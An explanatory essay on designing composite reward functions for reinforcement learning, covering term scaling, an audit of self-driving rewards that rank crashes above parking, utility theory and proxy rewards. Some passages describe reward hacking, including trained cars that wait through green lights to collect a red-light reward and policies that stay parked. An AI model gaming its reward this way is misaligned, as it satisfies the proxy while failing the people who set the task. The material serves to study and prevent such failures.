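# Why composite reward functions must rank behaviour correctly and put their terms on a common scale

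## What a composite reward function is and what is asked of it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train robots, self-driving cars and large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, with one point for a win and none for a loss. Most practical tasks have no such rules, so someone has to write the reward function by hand.

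That person usually wants several things at once. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine the measurements into one real number. A reward function built this way is called composite, and each of its components is called a term.

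Composite rewards are common. Every task in *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a simulated training ground for robots that work beyond Earth, has a composite reward with terms that reward progress and penalise undesirable behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training language models with small budgets, has a chapter on the five-component reward of a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and correct formatting as typical reward terms for language models in general.

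### Policy, trajectory and return

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and it is the thing that training changes. Formally, it gives a probability to each available action in each state of the world. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, one complete run of behaviour: a drive across town, a day of deliveries. For a language model a trajectory is one response, or one episode of using tools such as a search engine. The return of a trajectory is the total reward collected along it. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up. The sums below leave it out.)

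A policy can produce many trajectories, because traffic varies and most policies choose actions partly at random. Its expected return is the average return over those trajectories, and training adjusts the policy to make that average as large as possible.

A delivery robot leaves its depot each morning with 100 parcels. Its reward function adds 1 for each parcel delivered and subtracts 1 for each collision, so a day's return is the number of parcels delivered minus the number of collisions. On a careful run the robot delivers 90 parcels and hits nothing, for a return of 90. On a reckless run it delivers 95 and has 3 collisions, for a return of 92. A policy that produces the careful run with probability 0.9 and the reckless run with probability 0.1 has an expected return of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 92 = 90.2.

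### The weighted sum

The robot's reward is a simple case of the most common form of composite:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a term, and each w is its weight, the number the designer multiplies the term by. Here r₁ counts parcels and has weight 1, and r₂ counts collisions and has weight −1. The reward is the sum of the weighted terms, and the return is the sum of the rewards over time. Because these sums can be done in either order, the return of a whole run is the weighted sum of the terms' totals for that run, which is why two totals were enough to score each of the robot's days.

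Liang and colleagues point out that n separate rewards give n objectives, and in general no single policy maximises all of them. The usual solution is to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, which they call simple but sensitive to scale. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose a weighted sum partly because people can understand it, and because a designer who needs a nonlinear relationship can put it inside a term.

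Combining the terms into one number can give different runs the same score. A day with 90 parcels and no collisions scores 90, as does a day with 95 parcels and 5 collisions. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace a failure of language-model training to this merging: optimisation drifts toward whichever terms are easiest to raise.

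In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model produces a group of responses to one prompt and the reward function scores each of them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward has several terms, the standard approach, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) writes out in full, adds up the weighted terms before comparing responses, so the terms affect the update only through their total. If the robot's two runs made up such a group, the mean would be 91 and the standard deviation 1. The careful run would get an advantage of −1 and become less likely, and the reckless run would get +1 and become more likely.

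### Two requirements

Nothing in that loop can correct a bad reward, so the reward function must meet two requirements. First, when its designers prefer one run to another, it must give the preferred run the higher return. Second, its terms must be on scales that make their sum meaningful, so that each term has the influence its designers chose, regardless of the unit it was recorded in.

The first requirement, that a reward function rank behaviour correctly, is close to how the field now defines success. Shi and Knox call a reward function human-aligned when it follows a given preference ordering over trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures the degree to which a reward function's ordering agrees with a person's. Published reward functions for self-driving cars have often failed this requirement.

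The delivery robot's reward function also ranks behaviour incorrectly. Any sensible company would think five extra parcels are not worth three collisions and would want the careful run to rank higher, but the reckless run scores 92 and the careful run scores 90.

Now suppose an engineer records deliveries as a fraction of the 100 parcels loaded but leaves both weights unchanged. Two more runs help show the effect. In one, the robot delivers 90 parcels and has one collision. In the other, it never leaves its parking space.

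| Run | Parcels | Collisions | Return, counting parcels | Return, counting the fraction delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 95 | 3 | 92 | −2.05 |
| Careful | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0.90 |
| One collision | 90 | 1 | 89 | −0.10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful run now scores higher than the reckless one, 0.90 to −2.05, but staying parked, at 0, now scores higher than delivering 90 parcels with one collision, at −0.10. A full load of deliveries is worth 1 and so is avoiding one collision, so the delivery term does little more than rank runs with equal numbers of collisions. Early in training, while the robot still hits something most days, it would score higher by staying at the depot than by practising.

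The only change was the unit, which set the penalty for a collision in parcels. Suppose each collision subtracts *c* parcels from the score. The careful run beats the reckless run when 90 > 95 − 3*c*, or *c* > 5/3. The run with one collision beats staying parked when 90 − *c* > 0, or *c* < 90. Any penalty between those limits gives the company the order it wants. At 10 parcels per collision, for instance, the careful run scores 90, the run with one collision 80, the reckless run 65 and the parked robot 0. Without anyone choosing either figure, counting parcels had set the penalty at 1, which is too low, and counting fractions had set it at 100, which is too high.

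### Scaling the whole reward and scaling one term

Rescaling the entire reward, by contrast, does not change the ranking. If every return in the parcel-counting column is divided by 100, the reckless run still has the higher return, 0.92 to 0.90. In general, multiplying all returns by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each preserves their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this kind of change, called a positive affine change, also preserves the ranking of expected returns. The constant must be added to the return, because a constant added to the reward at every time step adds more to the returns of longer runs and can change their order.

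Shi and Knox express the same fact geometrically, treating the weights as the coordinates of an arrow. Only the arrow's direction affects the ranking, so weights of 1 and −1 give the same ranking as weights of 50 and −50. Switching from parcels to fractions while keeping the weights is equivalent to changing them from (1, −1) to (0.01, −1), which changes the arrow's direction. Similarly, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it cancels a factor common to the whole reward but not a factor on one term.

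The effect occurs in trained systems. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) begins with the different units that robot designers have to combine, such as square feet of floor cleaned, kilowatt-hours of energy and newtons of force. In the paper's simplest test, a system chooses among three actions, each with a reward for each of two objectives. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the trained policy settled on the compromise action, and with 0.1 and 0.9 it settled on the action best for the second objective. The researchers then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 and trained again with the same weights. Both policies switched to the action best for the first objective. In the second case, the multiplication had raised the first objective's effective weight from 0.1 to 2, compared with 0.9 for the second.

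They saw something similar in a simulated humanoid that had to run fast while using little energy. When they made the energy penalty ten times larger, policies trained on the weighted sum no longer reached high running scores. If such a penalty is large enough, the best policy is to do nothing, as with the parked robot.

Other experiments found much less sensitivity to the weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports tests on simulated arm movements, using a reward that combined a bonus for completing the task, a distance term and, in some versions, a penalty for effort. Without the effort penalty, any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to perfect accuracy in one task, although larger weights slowed training. Varying the distance weight over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. But when the effort weight was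 too large, the simulated user failed the task.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic. The difference between two runs' returns is the weighted sum of their differences on each term. If one run is at least as good as the other on every term, no choice of positive weights can rank it lower, and neither can a change of unit. For example, a run with 95 parcels and no collisions beats one with 90 parcels and 3 collisions, whatever the penalty per collision. The distance and bonus terms mostly agree because both reward getting to the target, but the effort term conflicts with them. Rescaling a term can reverse the ranking of two runs only when the terms rank them differently, and those are the cases in which a designer needs weights.

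### Ordinal scores, cardinal scores and prices

Measurement theory has terms for what went wrong with the robot. A score is ordinal if it shows only which of two things is better, and cardinal if the size of the difference is also meaningful. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) uses the standard example of an ordinal scale, the hardness of minerals. Any other numbers that put the minerals in the same order would work equally well.

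Ordinal terms cannot go into a sum. If the delivery term recorded only that the reckless run delivered more than the careful one, the two could score 2 and 1, or 1,000 and 1. If the reckless run then lost one point for each of its three collisions, it would rank below the careful run in the first case (−1 to 1) and above it in the second (997 to 1).

The robot's terms are on a stronger scale than that, because parcels and collisions are counts. Stevens puts counting foremost among the ratio scales, on which differences and ratios both have meaning and only the unit can be chosen. The sum still went wrong, and Saaty (1996), in *Ratio Scales Are Fundamental in Decision Making*, gives the general rule that measurements from different ratio scales cannot be added.

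*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) sets out a test that shows why the terms need a common scale. A statement about measurements is meaningful if its truth doesn't change under any permissible change of scale, made independently on each scale involved. "The reckless run delivered more parcels" stays true after a change from counts to fractions, but "The reckless run has the higher return" does not.

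Taken literally, Saaty's rule would forbid most of the reward functions in use. But quantities in different units can be added after conversion to a common unit, as shops add apples to bread by pricing both. A weight can convert a term this way if the designer treats it as an exchange rate and gives it units. Shi and Knox's driving example measures trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars, so the weight on duration can be in dollars per second. If duration is recorded in minutes instead, the weight must be sixty times larger to keep the ranking the same. Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit for driving rewards in general.

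A penalty can be well defined and still be wrong. If the company subtracted half a parcel per collision, and adjusted that figure correctly with every change of unit, the sum would mean the same thing on any scale, but it would rank the reckless run first, by 93.5 to 90.

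## Testing the ranking on rewards for self-driving cars

The delivery robot's reward was invented for illustration, but Knox and colleagues checked rewards that researchers had used to train driving systems. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they had to ask the other papers' authors for the missing details. In one of the ten tasks a collision appears to be impossible, which left nine rewards to test.

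### The ordering test

People find it hard to score drives consistently, but they can often tell immediately which of two drives is better. The ordering test uses these judgements by comparing the returns, G, of two trajectories, A and B, where people agree that B is better. If G(B) is not greater than G(A), the reward function ranks that pair incorrectly. The test does not measure how serious the error is, but it is unlikely to be minor if people feel strongly that B is better.

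In the first trajectory that Knox and colleagues chose, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trajectory with the crash a higher return.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town streets, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
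| Town streets, with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town streets, reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the crowd the paper prints −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The reward's formula gives −2,342, and the paper's later results agree with that.)

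To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues assumed that the car drove almost perfectly until the crash, and that the route was one kilometre long where they could not work out its length. In all seven failing rows, the crash scores at least 500 points more than the alternative, so modest changes to these assumptions would not reverse the result. They also left out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Discounting would generally have favoured the crash even more, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the rewards before it.

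### One reversal, term by term

The first row comes from *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator of that name. Its reward at each step is

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

where Δ means the change since the previous step. The terms are distance along the route in metres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage (c), and the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk (s) and the opposite lane (o). Since every term is a change, its total over a drive is its final value minus its starting value.

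Suppose the route is a kilometre long and the car crashes at 60 km/h after 500 metres, veering fully into the other lane.

| Term | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|
| Distance | +500 |
| Speed | +3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 |
| Sidewalk | 0 |
| Opposite lane | −2 |
| Total | about 501 |

A parked car gets 0 on every term, so the distance term causes the reversal. The damage term is too small to prevent it. If damage runs from 0 to 1, wrecking the car subtracts only as much reward as driving a fiftieth of a millimetre adds. *CARLA* does not state the range, but the damage reading would have to exceed 25 million before the crash ranked below parking.

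A collision penalty of more than 501 points would correct the order for this drive. On a two-kilometre route, the halfway crash comes after 1,000 metres, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,001 points. If a reward adds points for every metre, a long enough drive will outweigh any fixed penalty.

Similar arithmetic explains all but one of the other failures. On the roundabout, a car at the best-rewarded speed earns 10 points per metre and loses 10 for a collision, so one metre of driving cancels the penalty for a crash. In the motion-planner reward, most of the gap comes from the parked car, which loses about 17 points per second for being below the target speed. After six minutes it has lost thousands of points, while the penalty for a crash is 50.

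### The indifference-point test

Only the intersection and crowd rewards passed. But two rewards can agree that crashing is worse than parking and parking worse than arriving, and still differ on how much risk of a crash a trip is worth. Knox and colleagues measured this with a second test, which finds the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

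Here p is the probability of arriving safely, and 1 − p the probability of crashing halfway. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle))

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. The right side is what a crash loses compared with parking, divided by what a success gains. Adding 0.5 to the number of successful trips per crash, for the half-trip that ends in the crash, and multiplying by the route length gives kilometres per crash.

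The intersection reward has three terms: −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 0.01 on each of 100 steps, for a return of −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the probability p of a successful crossing satisfies p / (1 − p) = 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5, which gives p = 0.835. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is 0.11 kilometres per crash. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in six scores about the same as a car that never sets off.

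The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and its indifference point is 25 successful 40-metre trips per crash, or 1.02 kilometres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used crash statistics for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied their crash rate by 37 to estimate the effect of being legally drunk. None of the nine rewards set a standard as high as that drunk teenager's. Even under the strictest, driving would score better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. The seven rewards that failed the ordering test have no threshold at all, since under them even a certain crash beats parking. (One of the seven is for the racing game, which the authors exempt from real-world safety standards.)

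The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to police, and a short stretch of intersection or crowd is harder than an average stretch of road. Even if each 40-metre trip through the crowd counted as a full kilometre, the threshold would be only 26 kilometres per crash, compared with roughly 2,000 for the drunk teenager. For its threshold to match the teenager's figure, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

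### Shaping rewards

An untrained policy rarely completes a drive, so a reward given only on arrival leaves it little to learn from. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving. The policy then trains on the sum of these and the true reward, which measures the outcomes people want.

Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and called two more arguable. The shaping terms rewarded, for example, overtaking and distance from other cars, and penalised changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or turning the wheel. Such terms can encourage bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All ten of the rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely also lacked at least one item on their list of outcomes that matter in driving,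 though they call this count highly subjective.

Eight of those ten used shaping, and none of the eight identified which part of the reward was the true one. Only the racing-game paper discussed the harm shaping caused. Its cars missed the best line around the track because the reward encouraged them to drive towards the centre.

Of the nine rewards with computable returns, only the two without shaping passed the ordering test. This does not establish that shaping caused all seven failures. In CARLA, the distance term caused the reversal, but that term measures progress, as a driving reward should. The two rewards that passed also give no credit for getting part of the way.

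Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. In the best-known method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer assigns a score to every state, with zero for states that end a run, and adds the change in score to the reward at each step. Without discounting, these additions have the same total for every completed run from a given start, so they can guide learning without affecting the ranking. If CARLA's designers had rewarded distance this way, the car would have gained 500 points over the first 500 metres and lost them in the crash.

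### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from driving?

One objection to a penalty of 180,000 is that a car still learning to drive would score higher by staying parked than by practising, like the delivery robot at its depot. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns against an excessive penalty for leaving the lane, because the car tends to settle into waiting for the episode to run out.

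With the intersection reward, a larger collision penalty raises the share of crossings that must succeed before driving beats waiting. That share is 5% with a penalty of 1, 83% with a penalty of 10, and 98% with a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 180,000 it is 99.999%, which no policy achieves at the start of training.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that a permanently lenient penalty is the wrong remedy. Training could instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping with proper guarantees. They also point out that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty light enough for a beginner will do little to discourage crashes once the car has improved. The true reward describes the task, which stays the same as the car's driving improves.

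They therefore propose first setting the true collision weight from the risk people would accept on real roads. Training would begin with a smaller weight and raise it gradually to the true value as the car improves. The smaller weight is a temporary form of shaping, and once the weight reaches its true value, the car is training on the intended ranking. This seems right to me in principle, though the paper doesn't test it.

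Cars can also learn to stand still for reasons other than heavy crash penalties. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a car on Roach, a popular shaped reward, using larger batches of data per update than usual. On many routes the car got stuck standing still, because it still earned good rewards for its position and orientation. Roach also rewards a car for having zero speed at a red light, and some of the trained cars learned to wait through the green so they could collect more of that reward when the light turned red again.

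### Rewards since the survey

The closest thing to a later audit is a review by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the papers they reviewed still added up their terms, either without weights or with weights tuned by hand. They found only one method for validating a driving reward, the set of checks from Knox and colleagues, and doubted that anyone could apply all of those checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They did not compute returns, and nobody appears to have repeated the two tests on newer papers, though the arithmetic is simple enough to do for some individual rewards.

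Later papers adapted the roundabout reward. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up with the same lead author, raised the collision penalty from 10 to 200. If the car still collects its speed reward every tenth of a second, it earns about 10 points per metre, so a collision now cancels out the reward for 20 metres of driving instead of one. The halfway crash on the roundabout, after 62.5 metres, would still score higher than parking. The 2022 paper that warned about lane penalties built on this formula and kept the 200-point penalty. So did *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System* (2024), although it added another 200-point penalty for getting too close to a collision.

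Some newer rewards do better on the ordering test. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains many simulated cars together, giving each car 1 for reaching its goal and subtracting 0.75 for each collision. A car that crashes once and never arrives gets −0.75, less than the 0 for staying parked. But the episode continues after a crash, so a car that hits something and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, more than the parked car. If crashed cars never arrived, driving would have a higher average reward than parking once 43% of trips succeeded and the rest ended in a crash.

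*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and draws each car's collision penalty at random from a range of up to 4 points at 10 metres per second. Leaving aside its smaller terms, the harshest penalty puts the indifference point at 80% success, or one crash in five trips. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 for each waypoint along the route, and their harshest collision penalty at the same speed is 2 points. A car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes therefore outranks a parked one. They randomise the penalties to fill the simulation with different kinds of drivers, so it would be unfair to read those numbers as a safety standard.

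Other designers have chosen heavier penalties or changed them during training. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a collision penalty designed to be large enough to dominate every other term. *CORAL* (2026) trains in stages of increasing difficulty and phases in its traffic-rule term, including a large penalty for running red lights, from the second stage. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also adjusts its collision weight during training, which is close to the schedule that Knox and colleagues proposed. However, the final weight is the part of their proposal that matters most for safety, and using a schedule does not by itself determine that weight.

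The reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed to replace Roach departs most clearly from summed shaping terms. The car earns the percentage of the route it completes, up to 100. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce what it earns while they last, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. The CARLA simulator's driving score combines route completion with infractions. The resulting system scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and hit far fewer vehicles and pedestrians. Much of that gain came from training on 30 times as much data, which the simpler reward made practical. With equal data, the new reward's best score was 38 and Roach's was 34.

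Yet this reward fails the ordering test because it ranks a crash halfway, which returns 50 − 1 = 49, above staying parked, which returns 0. Failing the test does not always matter in practice. A reward that misranks crashing and parking can still rank a complete, clean drive above both, and a system that learns to drive cleanly may seldom have to choose between crashing and parking. The error matters when a clean drive is unlikely, as in severe weather, or when someone uses the return to decide whether a car is fit to drive.

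Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that the car would not lose points for starting to drive. But a fixed penalty can correct the ranking on routes of any length, because a whole route is always worth 100 points. With a penalty of 100, no crash before the destination could outrank parking. A halfway crash would return −50, and if every failed trip ended that way, driving would still beat parking when more than one trip in three succeeded.

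## Why the right order of outcomes is not enough

In the ordering test, people judge only which of two drives is better. This suggests that rewards could be easier to write, because perhaps a designer needs only the ranking and can use any numbers that preserve it.

The right order is enough when someone only has to choose one known outcome from a list. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, picks one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best answer. It picks the same answer whether it scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000.

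Training chooses a policy instead. Comparing two policies means comparing expected returns, which depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

### The same order with the opposite result

Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a crash returns −50, staying parked 0 and a successful trip 10. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked. If a crash returned −200 instead, the outcomes would be in the same order, but the policy would average 9 − 20 = −11 and lose to staying parked. The two policies tie when a crash returns −90.

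The order of the three outcomes does not determine whether the crash penalty should be −50 or −200. That choice depends on how much risk a trip is worth, which the indifference-point test measures. Driving breaks even at five successful trips per crash with a penalty of −50, and at twenty with −200.

The order of rewards is also not enough to determine the best action when a system collects many rewards in one run. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) describes a system that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The steady action earns a small reward every time. The risky action earns a big reward, but half the time it leads to a state where the system must spend a step earning nothing. Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier. If big, small and nothing are worth 2, 1 and 0, always taking the risky action is worth 3.2 and always taking the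 steady one is worth 2. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, their order is the same, but the risky action is worth 16 and the steady one 18.

Weng also identifies an exception: when the reward takes only one value besides zero, as when a system earns points only for reaching a goal, any positive value leads to the same best policies. Changing that value from 1 to 100 multiplies every expected return by 100, so their order stays the same.

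### Which changes of numbers are safe

A positive affine change to a return function never alters the ranking of expected returns. A gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so every policy is a gamble over trajectories. Conversely, if two return functions rank all gambles the same way by expected return, one must be a positive affine change of the other. Once the ranking of all gambles is fixed, a designer can therefore choose only the positive scale and the offset of the return function.

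This is part of the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. To see why it holds, let G and H be two return functions that rank all gambles alike, and let *b* be the best outcome and *w* the worst. (Assume the outcomes do not all tie.) For any outcome *x*, there is exactly one probability *p* at which getting *x* for certain has the same expected return under G as a gamble that gives *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise:

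G(x) = p G(b) + (1 − p) G(w)

Since H ranks all gambles as G does, the two must also tie under H, at the same *p*:

H(x) = p H(b) + (1 − p) H(w)

The first equation gives p = (G(x) − G(w)) / (G(b) − G(w)). Substituting this into the second gives

H(x) = a G(x) + c

where a = (H(b) − H(w)) / (G(b) − G(w)) and c = H(w) − a G(w). The multiplier *a* is positive because both functions rank *b* above *w*, and neither *a* nor *c* depends on *x*.

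In the driving example, *p* for the parked car is 50/60, or 83%, with the lighter crash penalty and 200/210, or 95%, with the heavier one. Parking therefore sits at a different point between a crash and a success under each penalty, so shifting or rescaling one reward cannot turn it into the other. A ranking of three outcomes leaves one such position unspecified, and a ranking of *n* outcomes leaves *n* − 2.

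The rest of the theorem states when a person's preferences can be written as expected returns at all. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
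- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues also show that people can reveal the size of a difference without naming a number, provided that they compare gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a coin toss that gives A or D and one that gives B or C. Then the improvement from B to A is exactly as large as the improvement from D to C.

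### Adding grades and counting wins

Even when outcomes are certain, ordinal terms cannot meaningfully be added, and this is as true of grades as it was of the delivery robot's scores. If response A gets 3 for correctness and 1 for style, while response B gets 1 and 2, A wins by 4 to 3. Relabelling the higher style grade as 5 keeps the order on style, but B then wins by 6 to 4.

Instead of adding grades, a designer could count the terms on which each response is better, but with three terms this can fail in another way.

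| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose we compare three responses, A, B and C, on correctness, brevity and safety. A beats B on correctness and brevity, B beats C on correctness and safety, and C beats A on safety and brevity. No reward function can agree with the majority of criteria on every pair, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle among voters in the eighteenth century.

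A single ordinal criterion can also produce a cycle when outcomes vary. Weng gives an example with five grades and three runs of 100 rewards each. The example compares two runs by drawing a reward at random from each and prefers the run whose reward is more likely to be better.

| Run | Rewards collected |
|---|---|
| First | 51 second-best, 49 worst |
| Second | 100 middle |
| Third | 49 best, 51 second-worst |

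The first run beats the second in 51% of draws, and the second beats the third in 51%. But the third beats the first in 74%, because its high grades beat all of the first run's grades and its low grades still beat the first run's low grades.

### Proxies that never mislead

Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy for the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the intended performance gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how closely a proxy must follow the true reward to rule this out completely.

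A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal scores when one is better, but it never reverses their order.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward for each is 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

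This proxy also ranks behaviour wrongly when chance is involved. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.5, but their true returns are 1 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. (The only exception is a true reward that is itself indifferent between all policies.)

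Their argument for policies that can toss a coin at the start of a run resembles the proof above. They mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, in every proportion. Any other policy ties with one mixture under the true reward and with one mixture under the proxy. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the proxy is hackable. If the two mixtures are the same for every policy, the expected returns under the two rewards are positive affine functions of each other.

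The result is just as strong when restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, but it is weaker for a finite list of policies. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some nontrivial proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies the same way the true reward does.

The delivery company from the first section could set its collision penalty anywhere between 5/3 and 90 parcels and still rank its four runs correctly. But if policies can vary deliveries and collisions independently, only one penalty ranks all policies correctly, and every other penalty is hackable.

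That standard is much stricter than most designers need, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, underrating any good policy counts against a proxy, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also does not necessarily lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. A slightly wrong collision penalty therefore does not cause reward hacking if the trained robot still does better than the one the company started with.

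### Preferences that no reward can express

Some preferences have no reward function that fits them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that makes all four ways of doing this optimal must make every direction optimal in every square, so a robot that keeps turning is optimal too.

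They also found an efficient way to check whether a Markov reward exists for a given task in a small, fully known environment, and to construct one if it does. They then tested randomly sampled sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. Rewards could capture fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

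Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a fifth condition that Markov rewards require. The condition concerns how the value of a future changes when one more step comes before it. A designer can often repair the failure by letting the reward function observe more. For example, a reward could penalise turning if the grid robot's state included its previous direction. A reward computed from the whole history needs only the original four conditions. Many language-model rewards are of this type because they score a finished response.

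Limits on averages are harder to express. Suppose the delivery company wants as many parcels delivered as possible, provided that collisions average no more than 1.5 a day. It then prefers the careful run, with 90 parcels and no collisions, to the reckless run, with 95 parcels and 3 collisions. Now suppose the robot stays parked on half of all days. Parked and careful days together average 45 parcels and no collisions, while parked and reckless days average 47.5 parcels and 1.5 collisions. Both mixtures satisfy the limit, so the company now prefers the one with the reckless run. Mixing the same third option into both runs has reversed its preference, which violates independence, so no expected return can represent what it wants. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A company in this position has to impose the limit separately from the reward, or decide that a fixed penalty per collision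 reflects what it really wants.

### Learning from ordinal rewards

Several researchers have tried to train systems on grades without assigning numbers to them. One motive is that the numbers are often arbitrary. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, also object that a numerical reward lets enough cured patients make up for one death. Ranking the outcomes would not settle that problem, because almost any treatment carries some risk of death, and choosing a treatment policy still requires judging how much benefit justifies how much risk.

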